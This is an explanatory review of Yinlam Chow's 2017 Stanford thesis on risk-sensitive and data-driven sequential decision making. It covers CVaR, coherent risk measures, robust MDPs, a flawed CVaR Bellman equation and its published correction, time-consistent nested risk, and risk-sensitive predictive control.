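# Yinlam Chow's Stanford thesis on risk-sensitive and data-driven sequential decision making

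## The thesis and its measures of risk

*Risk-Sensitive and Data-Driven Sequential Decision Making* is the doctoral thesis Yinlam Chow submitted to Stanford University in March 2017. It studies how a machine that makes a series of decisions should guard against rare, high-cost outcomes and errors in its own model of the world. Marco Pavone advised the thesis, and Chow credits Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Adobe Research and Shie Mannor of the Technion as collaborators on several of its topics. Some of the material had already appeared in conference papers with Pavone in 2013 and Ghavamzadeh in 2014. Chapter 2 covers planning that minimises the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. Chapter 3 presents learning algorithms that minimise expected cost while keeping tail risk under a limit, and tests them on an optimal stopping problem and an advertising system. Chapter 4 applies risk measures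 that stay consistent from one stage to the next to model predictive control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, acts, and plans again. Chapter 5 uses risk measures of that kind in a constraint and solves the resulting problem by dynamic programming, working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. Chow later worked at DeepMind and then at Google Research, according to the Google Research staff page *Yinlam Chow*.

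### Expected cost and what it leaves out

All four chapters use the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the system is in some state x. The decision maker chooses an action a, pays a cost C(x, a), and moves to a new state drawn from a probability distribution P(·|x, a) that depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The usual aim is to find the policy that minimises

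E[ C(x₀, a₀) + γC(x₁, a₁) + γ²C(x₂, a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less.

This objective is popular largely because it is easy to work with. The best policy depends only on the current state, so one can compute it from a Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Most risk-sensitive objectives lack this property. Chow recovers it by adding a number to the state, such as the cost so far, to form an augmented state.

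Expected cost does not measure how much costs vary. A policy that always costs 10 has the same expected cost as one that costs nothing 99 times in 100 and 1,000 the other time. Chow calls this variation "inherent uncertainty", and it is present even when the model is exactly right. "Model uncertainty" is the possibility that P or C is wrong, in which case the policy that is best under the model may perform badly in practice. Neither concern was new in 2017. Le Tallec's 2007 MIT thesis, *Robust, risk-sensitive, and data-driven control of Markov Decision Processes*, which Chow cites, had named the lack of a reliable model as a major barrier to using MDPs.

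Researchers had mostly treated inherent uncertainty and model uncertainty separately. For inherent uncertainty, they replaced the expectation with a risk measure, a function that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. For model uncertainty, they solved a robust MDP, choosing the policy that does best under the worst transition probabilities in a permitted set. Chow wants to handle both with one set of tools.

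### Measuring the tail

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the cost exceeded only in a chosen small fraction α of outcomes. If F(z) is the probability that the cost Z is at most z, VaR at level α is the smallest z with F(z) ≥ 1 − α. (The thesis sometimes writes α in place of 1 − α, as in Chapter 3; here α always means the tail fraction.) VaR suits engineers because limiting it amounts to a chance constraint, which caps the probability that a cost exceeds some threshold. Its weakness is that it does not measure how far costs go beyond the threshold.

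Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR(Z) = min over w of { w + E[(Z − w)₊] / α },

where (Z − w)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds w, or zero if it does not. Raising w by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and takes off P(Z > w)/α times as much from the second, so the two balance when the chance of exceeding w is α. The best w is therefore the VaR. At α = 1 CVaR equals the ordinary expectation, and as α shrinks to zero it approaches the largest possible cost.

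A car insurance example from a tutorial, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, makes the difference concrete. A driver has a 7.5% chance of a minor accident costing $2,500 and a 0.5% chance of a major one costing $10,000. Restated as costs, the figures for three levels of cover are:

| Cover | Expected cost | VaR, α = 0.25 | CVaR, α = 0.25 | VaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
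|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $237.50 | $0 | $950 | $2,500 | $3,250 |
| $112 premium, $2,000 deductible | $272 | $112 | $752 | $2,112 | $2,112 |
| $322 premium, $100 deductible | $330 | $322 | $354 | $422 | $422 |

Going uninsured has the lowest expected cost. It also has the lowest VaR at α = 0.25, because accidents of both kinds together make up only 8% of outcomes and so fall within the worst 25%, which VaR leaves out. The fullest cover has the lowest CVaR at both levels. If the major accident cost $1,000,000 instead, the uninsured driver's VaR at α = 0.05 would still be $2,500, but the CVaR would rise to $102,250.

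### Coherence and the risk envelope

Chow wants risk measures that are coherent, meaning they obey four axioms. The reasons given here for the axioms largely follow Petrik and Ghavamzadeh.

- Convexity: the risk of a mixture of two costs is at most the same mixture of their risks, so diversifying never hurts.
- Monotonicity: if one cost is no higher than another in every outcome, its risk is no higher either.
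- Translation invariance: adding a certain cost of a raises the risk by exactly a.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by it, so that changing currency changes nothing of substance.

VaR is not convex. For example, if two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100 and α = 0.05, each loan has a VaR of 0. Splitting the money equally between them raises the chance of some loss to 7.84%, so the VaR rises to 50, and spreading the money appears to have created risk. CVaR, by contrast, falls from 80 for either loan alone to 51.6 for the mixture.

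The result that ties the thesis together is a representation theorem, which Chow takes from a textbook by Shapiro, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński. A risk measure ρ is coherent if and only if there is a closed, bounded and convex set U of probability distributions such that

ρ(Z) = max over Q in U of E_Q[Z].

The set U is the risk envelope, and every coherent risk is the expected cost under the worst distribution in it. Any maximum of expectations obeys the four axioms. Conversely, convexity and positive homogeneity make ρ a maximum of linear functions, each a weighted sum of the costs in the different outcomes. Monotonicity makes the weights non-negative and translation invariance makes them add up to one, so they are probabilities.

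Under the CVaR envelope, an imagined adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by a factor between 0 and 1/α, as long as the new probabilities sum to one. With α = 0.05, the largest factor is 20. For the uninsured driver, the adversary raises the probability of the major accident from 0.5% to 10% and assigns the remaining 90% to the minor accident, a factor of 12. The expected cost is then 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 2,500 = 3,250, which is the CVaR in the table.

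The theorem means that someone who trusts the model but wants to avoid bad tail outcomes can be minimising the same quantity as someone who distrusts the model but cares only about averages. Chow names this equivalence as the main motivation for treating inherent and model uncertainty together, and Chapter 2 extends it from a single gamble to CVaR planning over many steps.

The equivalence covers only some model errors, because the CVaR adversary can only reweight outcomes that the model already allows. An outcome the modeller forgot keeps probability zero. The size of the envelope is set by α, which reflects a preference about risk, not evidence about how wrong the model is likely to be. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a given envelope covers the errors in a real model.

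### An example that needs correcting

The main alternative to CVaR in the thesis is entropic risk, ρ(Z) = log(E[e^(θZ)])/θ, where a larger θ means more aversion to risk. For small θ, it is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. Chow objects that it concentrates behaviour on a few options. For example, he argues that a planner using entropic risk would send a whole swarm of drones meant to map unknown terrain down a few low-cost routes, which would defeat the purpose of the mission.

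Chow's Example 1.3.1 is meant to show the problem. One policy leads to costs of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 14, all equally likely, and the other to costs of 8 or 12, also equally likely. Chow correctly reports entropic risks of 13.113 and 11.654 at θ = 2, so the narrower policy is better by that measure. He also reports CVaRs of 10.833 and 12 at α = 0.6, which would make the wider policy better by CVaR, but these figures do not follow from his formula. Both CVaRs should be 11.33. The worst 60% of the wider policy's outcomes consists of 14, 12 and 10, with probability 1/6 each, and 8 with probability 1/10. For the narrower policy, it consists of 12 with probability 1/2 and 8 with probability 1/10.

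| Measure | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 14 | 8 or 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 9 | 10 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.2 | 10.11 | 10.39 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 2 | 13.113 | 11.654 |
| CVaR, α = 0.8 | 10.17 | 10.50 |
| CVaR, α = 0.6 | 11.33 | 11.33 |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 12.50 | 12.00 |

The contrast Chow wanted does appear at α = 0.8, so his point holds, but it is weaker than he presents it. CVaR ranks the wide policy higher only when α is above two thirds. It ranks the two policies equally when α is between a half and two thirds, and ranks the narrow policy higher when α is below a half. The entropic risk ranking also reverses, at a θ of about 0.29, and the example's θ of 2 lies outside the range from 0 to 1 that Chow himself sets. The example compares a very cautious entropic planner with a mildly cautious CVaR planner. If the entropic planner were mildly cautious and the CVaR planner very cautious,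 their rankings would swap.

A better objection to entropic risk is that it fails positive homogeneity, although it satisfies convexity, monotonicity and translation invariance. (Petrik and Ghavamzadeh wrongly say that it fails translation invariance. Adding a constant cost a multiplies e^(θZ) by e^(θa) and so adds exactly a to the risk.) In this example, if the costs are in dollars and θ is 0.2, the wide policy wins. If the same costs are given in dimes, the numbers are ten times as large, so keeping θ at 0.2 gives the same comparison as θ = 2 did in dollars, and the narrow policy wins. Changing the currency unit can't change which policy has the lower CVaR, because α is a fraction of outcomes and has no units.

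### Could adjusted rewards do the same job?

A practitioner might doubt the need for any of this. If some states are dangerous, why not make them more expensive and minimise expected cost as usual? Chow calls this reward shaping and argues against it in section 1.5. (In reinforcement learning the term often means something narrower, adjustments designed to leave the best policy unchanged.)

Chow opens by saying that reward shaping is equivalent to decision making with entropic risk, a result he attributes to a 1972 paper by Howard and Matheson. If this were true, it would damage his case, because he complains that reward shaping offers too little protection against model error. Entropic risk equals the maximum, over all distributions, of the expected cost minus a penalty that grows with the distribution's distance from the original. Reward shaping would therefore have protection against model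 error built in.

The equivalence is false for ordinary rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, because the exponential of a total cost is a product of per-step terms and generally can't be rewritten as a sum of them. A two-step example shows this. Suppose each step costs 0 or 1, and the adjusted costs of the two steps add up to e^(θ × total cost) on every path. The paths (0, 0) and (1, 1) together use the same four adjusted costs as the paths (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two pairs must have the same sum. That requires 1 + e^(2θ) = 2e^θ, which holds only when θ = 0.

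Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a much more general version. For discount factors of at least 0.5, if two reward functions rank all trajectories in the same order, then the total reward under one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the total under the other. No reward function can therefore reproduce the exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utilities that economists use to model risk aversion. This result supports Chow's conclusion, although it contradicts his premise.

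Skalse and Abate also describe the limits of the result. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward function makes that policy optimal, but rewards cannot rank all the imperfect policies correctly. Rewards can express any transformation of the total if the environment is shaped like a tree, because each end state then reveals the whole path that led to it and no separate memory of the path is needed.

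Chow's evidence on model error is thinner. He cites work by Rajeswaran and colleagues that uses CVaR to train a policy on an ensemble of simulated environments so that it will carry over to an unfamiliar one. This supports CVaR but does not test shaping. For the claim that shaping often leaves a larger gap from the optimum, he cites a paper he co-wrote, *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016). The paper proposes choosing the policy whose advantage over an existing baseline is largest under the worst plausible model. A reward-adjusted MDP is one of the comparison methods and is described in an appendix. Even if the proposed method clearly performed best, that would support robust planning against a baseline and would not show that CVaR beats adjusted rewards.

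Chow uses football to argue that the right attitude to risk can reverse while the aim stays the same. With ten minutes left, a team that is one goal down should attack and take risks, but a team that is one goal up should keep the ball. He writes that "it is unclear how one can design such a strategy" with standard reward shaping.

In *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills*, the paper Chow takes the example from, Mankowitz, Tamar and Mannor (2016) aim to maximise the probability that the total reward reaches a threshold by the end of play. They add the reward accumulated so far to the state and replace the original rewards with a single reward at the final step, which is 1 if the total has reached the threshold and 0 if it has not. The expected value of this new reward is the probability of success, so an ordinary algorithm for maximising expected reward can solve the problem.

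Some invented numbers show why this works. Suppose attacking gives a 30% chance of scoring and a 30% chance of conceding before the whistle, holding the ball gives 5% of each, and at most one more goal is possible. Both tactics then leave the expected goal difference unchanged, whatever the score. But if a win is worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, a team behind by one goal expects 0.15 from attacking and 0.025 from holding, while a team ahead by one expects 0.85 from attacking and 0.975 from holding. A planner that maximizes this expected value attacks when behind and holds when ahead without any risk measure, because the score is part of the state.

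Mankowitz and colleagues call their objective risk-sensitive, and Chow could fairly reply that a reward on an augmented state is not what he means by standard shaping. But his own CVaR methods need an augmented state too. Adjusted rewards cannot express these attitudes to risk on the plain state, but once the state includes the score, the football example no longer counts against them.

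## CVaR as protection against a wrong model

Most of Chapter 2 comes from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015), and the thesis adds an algorithm for learning from samples. The task is to find the policy with the lowest CVaR of total discounted cost, where the policy may use the whole history, not just the current state.

The chapter has two main theoretical results. One interprets CVaR as protection against errors in the transition probabilities and needs only a small correction. The other, that a Bellman equation yields the best policy, is false, though no counterexample appeared until 2023.

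### An adversary with a budget

Suppose an adversary can alter the transition probabilities at every step. At step t it multiplies the probability of moving from state x to state x′ under action a by a factor δₜ(x′|x, a), and the altered probabilities must still sum to one. Along every possible path, the factors must satisfy

δ₁ × δ₂ × … × δ_T ≤ 1/α.

By Proposition 2.2.1, the CVaR of the total cost at level α equals the highest expected cost this adversary can cause. With α = 0.05 the budget is 20, so the adversary can double the probability of a bad transition four times along a path but not five, because 2⁵ = 32 exceeds the budget. Chow describes this as a limit on the "number of things that can go wrong". The adversary in a standard robust MDP gets a fresh budget at every stage and could double the probability every time, so the resulting policies are much more conservative.

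An example with two coin tosses shows that the proposition is not quite right. Each coin is fair and each head costs 1. After the first toss, the system moves to the same state whatever the result. The total cost is 2 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 1/4, so at α = 0.75 the CVaR is (2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2)/0.75 = 4/3.

The adversary's factors depend only on the current state, so it must choose a single probability of heads, p, for the first coin and another, q, for the second. Each of the four paths originally has probability 1/4 and the budget is 4/3, so no path can have a probability above 1/3. The two paths that start with a head have a combined probability of p, so p is at most 2/3. At p = 2/3, both of those paths must have probability 1/3, so q is 1/2. The expected cost is then 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, and no other choice of p and q gives more.

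An adversary that remembers the first toss can reach 4/3. It raises the first coin's chance of heads to 2/3. After a head it does not change the second coin, and after a tail it makes the second coin certain to land heads. The product of the factors is 4/3 on each of the three paths with a head and zero on the path with two tails.

The mistake is in one step of the proof, which is the same in the thesis's appendix and in the 2015 paper. Chow multiplies the factors along each path into a single weight, then maximises over all path weights that lie between 0 and 1/α and average to one. Every memoryless adversary produces weights in this set. All weights in the set can be split into factors that depend on the history, but some can't be split into factors that depend only on the current state. The proposition is therefore correct for an adversary with memory, but for a memoryless one CVaR is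 an upper bound.

This is the safer way to be wrong, because a policy with a low CVaR still has a low expected cost under every memoryless error within the budget. But if the real errors are memoryless, as when someone has mismeasured a transition probability, CVaR may be more cautious than necessary.

### A Bellman equation over risk levels

To compute CVaR one step at a time, Chow starts from a theorem by Pflug and Pichler. If the policy is fixed, the CVaR at level y from state x is

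C(x, a) + γ max over ξ of Σ P(x′|x, a) ξ(x′) CVaR at level yξ(x′) from x′,

where the factors ξ(x′) lie between 0 and 1/y and average to one. The changing level keeps track of the adversary's budget. An adversary that starts with 1/y and uses a factor of ξ on the next state has 1/(yξ) left, which is the budget for risk level yξ. Once it has spent everything the level is 1, and only the ordinary expected cost remains.

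In the coin example, the level starts at 0.75, then rises to 1 after a head or falls to 0.5 after a tail. A fair coin has an expected cost of 1/2 and a CVaR of 1 at level 0.5, so the total is 2/3 × (1 + 1/2) + 1/3 × 1 = 4/3, as before.

Chow then adds the risk level to the state and writes V(x, y) for the lowest CVaR that any policy can achieve from state x at level y. The proposed Bellman equation is

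V(x, y) = min over a of [ C(x, a) + γ max over ξ of Σ P(x′|x, a) ξ(x′) V(x′, yξ(x′)) ].

By Theorem 2.3.3, the best achievable CVaR is the only solution of this equation. By Theorem 2.3.4, an optimal policy takes the minimising action at the current state and level, then multiplies the level by the factor for the next state.

Value iteration applies the right-hand side repeatedly to an initial guess. It converges from any guess because each round multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ. Because y can take any value between 0 and 1, in practice a computer can store V only at selected values of y and has to estimate the rest.

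Chow interpolates y·V(x, y) rather than V because y times the CVaR at level y is the amount that the worst fraction y of outcomes contributes to the expected cost. As y grows, the added outcomes have costs no higher than those already included, so the curve is concave. If there are finitely many outcomes, the curve consists of straight segments, which suits linear interpolation. Concavity also makes the adversary's problem easy to solve, here as a linear program. Apart from the lowest levels, each grid level is a constant multiple θ of the previous one. The interpolation error shrinks as θ approaches 1 and the lowest positive level approaches 0.

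Interpolation makes the cost look lower than it is, because a straight line between two points of a concave curve lies on or below the curve. Chow calls the interpolated value a "conservative estimate" of the optimum, which is wrong for costs, since a conservative estimate of a cost would err on the high side.

When the transition probabilities P are unknown, Chow uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from sampled transitions. For a given state and action, the algorithm draws several next states, solves the adversary's problem using their observed frequencies in place of P, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the result. One version updates every state-action pair in each round. The other updates only the pair it is visiting and has to visit every pair infinitely often.

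The convergence theorems for both versions require the number of samples per update to grow without limit. With a single sample, the adversary would have to give the only outcome a factor of 1, so the algorithm would learn the ordinary expected cost at every risk level. Chow suggests drawing the extra samples from a simulator or a store of past transitions.

### Where the equation fails

An invented example shows that Theorem 2.3.3 is false. The process moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 has a cost of 3. In state 1, the decision maker chooses between a certain cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. There is no discounting, and α = 0.5.

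If the decision maker takes the sure cost, every outcome costs 4, so the CVaR is 4. With the gamble, the worst half of the outcomes consists of a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and a cost of 3 with probability 0.4, so the CVaR is (1 + 1.2)/0.5 = 4.4. Choosing between them at random can't bring the CVaR below 4, so 4 is the best achievable value.

To see what the equation gives, let q be the probability that the adversary assigns to state 1. The original probability is 1/2, so the factor is 2q and the risk level in state 1 is 0.5 × 2q = q. The sure cost is worth 4 at any level. The gamble has a CVaR of 10 up to level 0.2 and 2/q above it. The equation uses whichever is lower, which is the sure cost when q is below a half and the gamble when q is above a half. The adversary's expected cost is then

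- 4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + q, for q up to a half;
- 2 + 3(1 − q) = 5 − 3q, for q above a half.

The maximum is 3.5, at q = 1/2. No policy can achieve this, because the decision maker would need to know q before choosing between the sure cost and the gamble, but q is only used to calculate the CVaR of a policy that is already fixed.

The correct problem is to choose the policy that minimises the adversary's maximum. The equation instead lets the adversary choose first, which can lower the value but never raise it. Chow makes this swap in the appendix, in the last step of an induction, without justifying it.

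In this example, the two actions tie at level 0.5, so the equation does not favor the better one. It can also favor a worse action over the best one. Suppose state 1 has a third action that costs 5 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise.

| Choice in state 1 | Total costs and their probabilities | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure cost | 4 (50%), 3 (50%) | 4.0 |
| Gamble | 10 (10%), 3 (50%), 0 (40%) | 4.4 |
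| Third option | 5 (20%), 3 (50%), 1 (30%) | 3.8 |

The third option is now the best choice, but the equation never selects it and still returns 3.5, because at every risk level in state 1 either the sure cost or the gamble has a lower CVaR. The third option does well overall because its costs of 5 fill only two fifths of the worst half, and the 3s from state 2 fill the rest. Comparing the options within state 1, one risk level at a time, doesn't show this advantage.

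### The published correction

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) published the correction in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. Their counterexample has the same structure but uses rewards, so higher is better. One state gives a reward of 10. In the other, which is equally likely, the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. At α = 0.5 the best achievable CVaR is 0, but the equation gives 4. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the error is in the equation itself.

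Ghavamzadeh and Petrik are among the paper's authors, and the acknowledgements thank Chow for comments that inspired it. The paper lists several later algorithms that relied on the faulty result, and an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. It suggests that the mistake went unnoticed because the decomposition works for evaluating a fixed policy. A similar equation also works for optimising VaR, because VaR for rewards can be written as a maximum over ways of dividing up the risk level, and swapping two maximums doesn't change the answer.

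*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains why even evaluation goes wrong once the policy's actions depend on the risk level. The computed value can be better than the policy's true CVaR but never worse. In the example with two options, a policy that breaks the tie at level 0.5 in favour of the gamble always gambles in state 1, and its true CVaR is 4.4. The adversary that produces 4.4 gives state 1 a probability of 0.2, which makes the risk level there also 0.2. At that level the policy prescribes the sure cost, so the equation never evaluates the gamble against this adversary.

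Godbout and Durand also refute the claim that one run of value iteration finds the best policy for every risk level. They give an example with three actions in which starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to level 0.5 in the same state. Each starting level requires a different action there, so no deterministic rule based on the state and the risk level can be optimal for all three. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

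Some of the chapter's results still hold despite the counterexamples. The equation has exactly one solution, and value iteration converges. Q-learning also converges, but to the solution of the interpolated equation, which may be lower than the CVaR of any policy. Theorem 2.4.4, which bounds the distance between the computed value and the best achievable CVaR, fails for the same reason. The chapter's extension to a weighted average of expected cost and CVaR also fails, since CVaR alone is a special case of it.

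The equation's solution is still a lower bound on the best achievable CVaR, and the true CVaR of any policy is an upper bound. In the example with three options, the equation gives 3.5 and the sure cost is 4, so from these two numbers alone we can conclude that the optimum lies between them. If the gap is small, the policy is nearly optimal, even though the theorem meant to guarantee this is false.

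Most repairs add the cost or reward accumulated so far to the state in place of the risk level. Hau and colleagues confirm that the flaw does not affect this approach. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses it with a reward budget that shrinks as rewards arrive. In the standard version of the method, rewards become sparse, which makes it hard to tell which earlier actions produced them. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) proposes a new Bellman operator to address this.

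Another option is to change the risk measure. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Su, 2025) proves that Q-learning reaches the optimum for entropic risk and entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) without discounting. For costs, EVaR is the minimum over θ of the entropic risk plus log(1/α)/θ. Unlike entropic risk, EVaR is positively homogeneous, because θ adjusts to the scale of the costs. Su's result doesn't extend to CVaR.

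### The grid-world test

Chow tested value iteration on a simulated vehicle crossing a map of 64 by 53 cells. Obstacles filled 80 cells, leaving 3,312 states. Each move cost 1, and with probability 0.05 the vehicle moved to a random neighbouring cell. Hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the run. The discount factor was 0.95. The algorithm used 21 risk levels and took about two hours. As α fell, the planned routes became slightly longer and collisions less likely.

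To test robustness, Chow computed two policies on the original map, a risk-averse one at α = 0.11 and a risk-neutral one at α = 1. He then made 20 altered maps, moving each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times on every map.

| Policy | Failures in 400 runs | Mean cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, α = 1 | over 120 | 18.137 |
| CVaR, α = 0.11 | 5 | 18.878 |

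These failure rates come from counting simulated crashes, so they hold whether or not the α = 0.11 policy minimizes CVaR. A rate of just over 1% is a large improvement over one of more than 30%.

The extra cost of safety looks like 4%, but discounting hides most of it. The start and the destination are 48 cells apart, so costs of about 18 must be discounted totals. Undoing the discount gives roughly 46 moves for the risk-neutral policy and 56 for the CVaR policy, which makes the safer route about a fifth longer. (The 46 is slightly too low for a distance of 48, so some detail of the published set-up must be a little off.)

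Discounting also makes the risk-neutral policy a weak baseline. A crash after 30 moves has a total discounted cost of about 24, only 6 more than a successful run, so minimising expected cost does little to keep the planner well away from obstacles. Chow didn't compare the CVaR policy with a standard robust MDP, or with a risk-neutral planner given a higher crash penalty, which might have closed much of the gap.

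Proposition 2.2.1 doesn't explain the result, because the altered maps put obstacles in cells that the model treats as free, and the proposition's adversary can't do that. The CVaR planning accounted for random slips into obstacles at their original positions. A route with enough clearance for those slips also has some clearance when an obstacle moves by one cell.

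## Risk that is reassessed at every stage

The CVaR of Chapter 2 is a static risk because the planner assesses the total cost once, before the first step. With a dynamic risk, the planner assesses the remaining costs again at each later stage. These later assessments can contradict the first one, and Chapters 4 and 5 use risk measures that rule this out.

### Assessments that contradict each other

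Example 1.3.5 amounts to two tosses of one coin. The probability of heads, p, is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the planner assumes whichever value is worse. The cost is 100 if the two tosses differ and 0 if they match.

After the first toss, the planner rates the gamble at 60 whichever way the coin fell. After heads, the worse value is p = 0.4, which gives tails a probability of 0.6, and after tails, the worse value is p = 0.6. Before the first toss, a single value of p must apply to both branches. Either value gives a 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 chance of two different results, so the rating is 48. The planner therefore rates a sure cost of 50 as worse than the gamble before the first toss, but better than the gamble after either result.

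This can cost the planner money. Suppose an insurer will take over the gamble for 50 today or 55 tomorrow. The planner refuses today because 50 is more than 48, then pays 55 tomorrow to avoid a risk of 60.

Assessments based on CVaR can reverse in the same way. In another example from Chow's first chapter, the process moves to one of two equally likely states, each with three equally likely final costs. The costs are 20, −22 and −22 in one state and 10, −12 and −14 in the other, where negative costs are gains. At α = 2/3 the CVaR is −1 in both states, which is acceptable if the limit is 0. At the start, the worst two thirds of outcomes are 20, 10, −12 and −14, which average 1, so the CVaR is 1 and the same gamble is unacceptable.

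Chow offers this example as a failure of chance constraints. He writes that the probability of a cost of at most 0 is below 2/3 at the start but at least 2/3 in both later states. But the probability at the start is the average of the later two, so it cannot be below 2/3 if neither of them is, and in this example all three are exactly 2/3.

His remaining example limits the variance of the total cost. One policy costs 10 or 20 with equal probability, so its variance is 25. The other always costs 20, because it adds a needless 10 whenever the first stage goes well. A variance limit below 25 forces the planner to choose the second policy. This is a strong objection to variance, but it doesn't apply to CVaR, which satisfies the monotonicity axiom that variance violates.

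### Why consistency requires nesting

A dynamic risk measure is time-consistent if it never produces such reversals. Suppose two plans have the same costs up to stage k, and in every situation at stage k the first plan is no riskier than the second. The first plan must then be no riskier at any earlier stage. Chow obtains this property by nesting one-step risks:

ρ(Z₀, …, Z_N) = Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + … + ρ_{N−1}(Z_N) … )).

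Here Zₖ is the cost at stage k, and ρₖ is a one-step coherent risk measure. The calculation starts with the last cost, replaces it with its risk one stage earlier, adds the cost of that stage, and repeats. In the coin example, the risk tomorrow is 60 in both situations, so the nested risk today is also 60.

Andrzej Ruszczyński proved in 2010 that every time-consistent measure has this nested form under weak assumptions, mainly that adding a known cost raises the risk by that amount and that a stream of zero costs has zero risk. Any stream of future costs is as risky, in every situation tomorrow, as a single cost tomorrow equal to the stream's risk at that point. Time consistency then makes the two equally risky today, so today's risk is the one-step risk of tomorrow's risk.

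In general ρₖ could depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov risk measure allows it to depend only on the current state and the transition probabilities of the chosen action. The Bellman equation is then

V(x) = min over a of [ C(x, a) + γ max over Q in U(x, a) of Σ Q(x′)V(x′) ],

where U(x, a) is the one-step risk envelope. No augmented state is needed. By monotonicity, lowering the risk in one next state can never raise the risk today, so the planner can choose the best action in each state separately. That was the step that failed for static CVaR, where the best action in one state depended on the costs in another.

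### The price of consistency

Suppose a task has two independent steps, each of which fails with probability 0.1 at a cost of 1. The total cost is 2 with probability 0.01 and 1 with probability 0.18. At α = 0.1, the static CVaR is (2 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.09)/0.1 = 1.1. Nested CVaR takes the worst tenth of outcomes at each step separately. Those outcomes are all failures, so each step adds 1 and the nested CVaR is 2.

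The gap widens with the number of steps. With ten such steps, the expected cost is 1 and the static CVaR is about 2.85, but the nested CVaR is 10, the cost if every step fails. The probability that every step fails is one in ten billion.

This happens because nested risk is equivalent to a standard robust MDP in which the adversary gets a new budget (here 10) at every step. Chow credits this equivalence to Takayuki Osogami. In Chapter 2, where he argues for static CVaR, Chow calls nested risk "very conservative".

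A planner can offset some of this by choosing a larger α. For two steps, nested CVaR matches the static value of 1.1 at α ≈ 0.18, and for ten steps it matches the static value of 2.85 at α ≈ 0.35. But α then has to change with the length of the task, and it no longer describes a fraction of total outcomes. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) says that static risk is appealing mainly because it is easy to interpret, and that nested measures typically are not.

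### The thesis uses both kinds

In Chapter 1, Chow warns that static risks "generally lead to irrational behaviors", yet he builds Chapters 2 and 3 on static CVaR and chance constraints. In Section 6.2, the part of the conclusion about time consistency, he repeats the criticism and lists the use of time-consistent risk measures as a major contribution, without mentioning that two of the four main chapters use static ones. He also credits the consistent approach with leading to data-driven algorithms for large problems, but the thesis's learning algorithms are in Chapters 2 and 3, and Chapters 4 and 5 assume known transition probabilities.

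CVaR can be partly defended because the reversals above come from applying the same α at every stage, whereas the decomposition in Chapter 2 changes the risk level along the way. In the example with six final costs, the level falls from 2/3 to 1/3 in the first state, where the CVaR is 20, and rises to 1 in the second, where the CVaR is −16/3. The adversary gives these states probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, so the weighted average of the two CVaRs is 1, the same as the CVaR at the start. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) accordingly classes this kind of decomposition as time-consistent.

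This makes the assessment of a fixed plan consistent, but the planner may still want to change the plan. In the earlier example with three options in state 1, the best plan at α = 0.5 was the third option, which costs 5 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise. Once the process is in state 1, that option has a CVaR of 4.2 at the original level and 5 at the adjusted level of 0.4, so the sure cost of 4 is better at both levels. A planner who minimises static CVaR therefore has to commit to the third option in advance. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes solutions to static problems as "optimal precommitment strategies".

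### Predictive control

Chapter 4 applies nested risk to model predictive control, in which the controller replans after every action. Action a moves the linear system from state x to Ax + Ba, and at every step a random disturbance selects the matrices A and B from a finite list. The quadratic cost penalises control effort and the state's distance from zero.

A basic requirement in control is stability, meaning that the state returns towards zero. Chow calls a system risk-sensitively stable if the nested risk of the squared distance from zero shrinks at least geometrically. Example 4.4.3 shows that this condition is stricter than the usual one on the expected square. At each step, x² is multiplied by 0.5 with probability 0.2 and by 1.1 with probability 0.8, so its expected value is multiplied by 0.98 and shrinks to zero over time.

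Under nested CVaR at α = 0.5, the risk grows. By trying one distribution in the risk envelope, Chow shows that the growth factor is at least 1.0455. The exact factor is 1.1, because the worst half of outcomes contains only the larger multiplier. So even at α = 0.5, the test here is the same as a worst-case test. The system passes only if α is above 0.96.

A system like this probably should not count as unstable. Starting from x² = 1, the nested risk after 50 steps is about 117, which is the value x² reaches if the larger multiplier occurs at every step. The chance of that is about 1 in 70,000. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 is at most twice the expected value, so it is below 0.73 after 50 steps and keeps falling towards zero.

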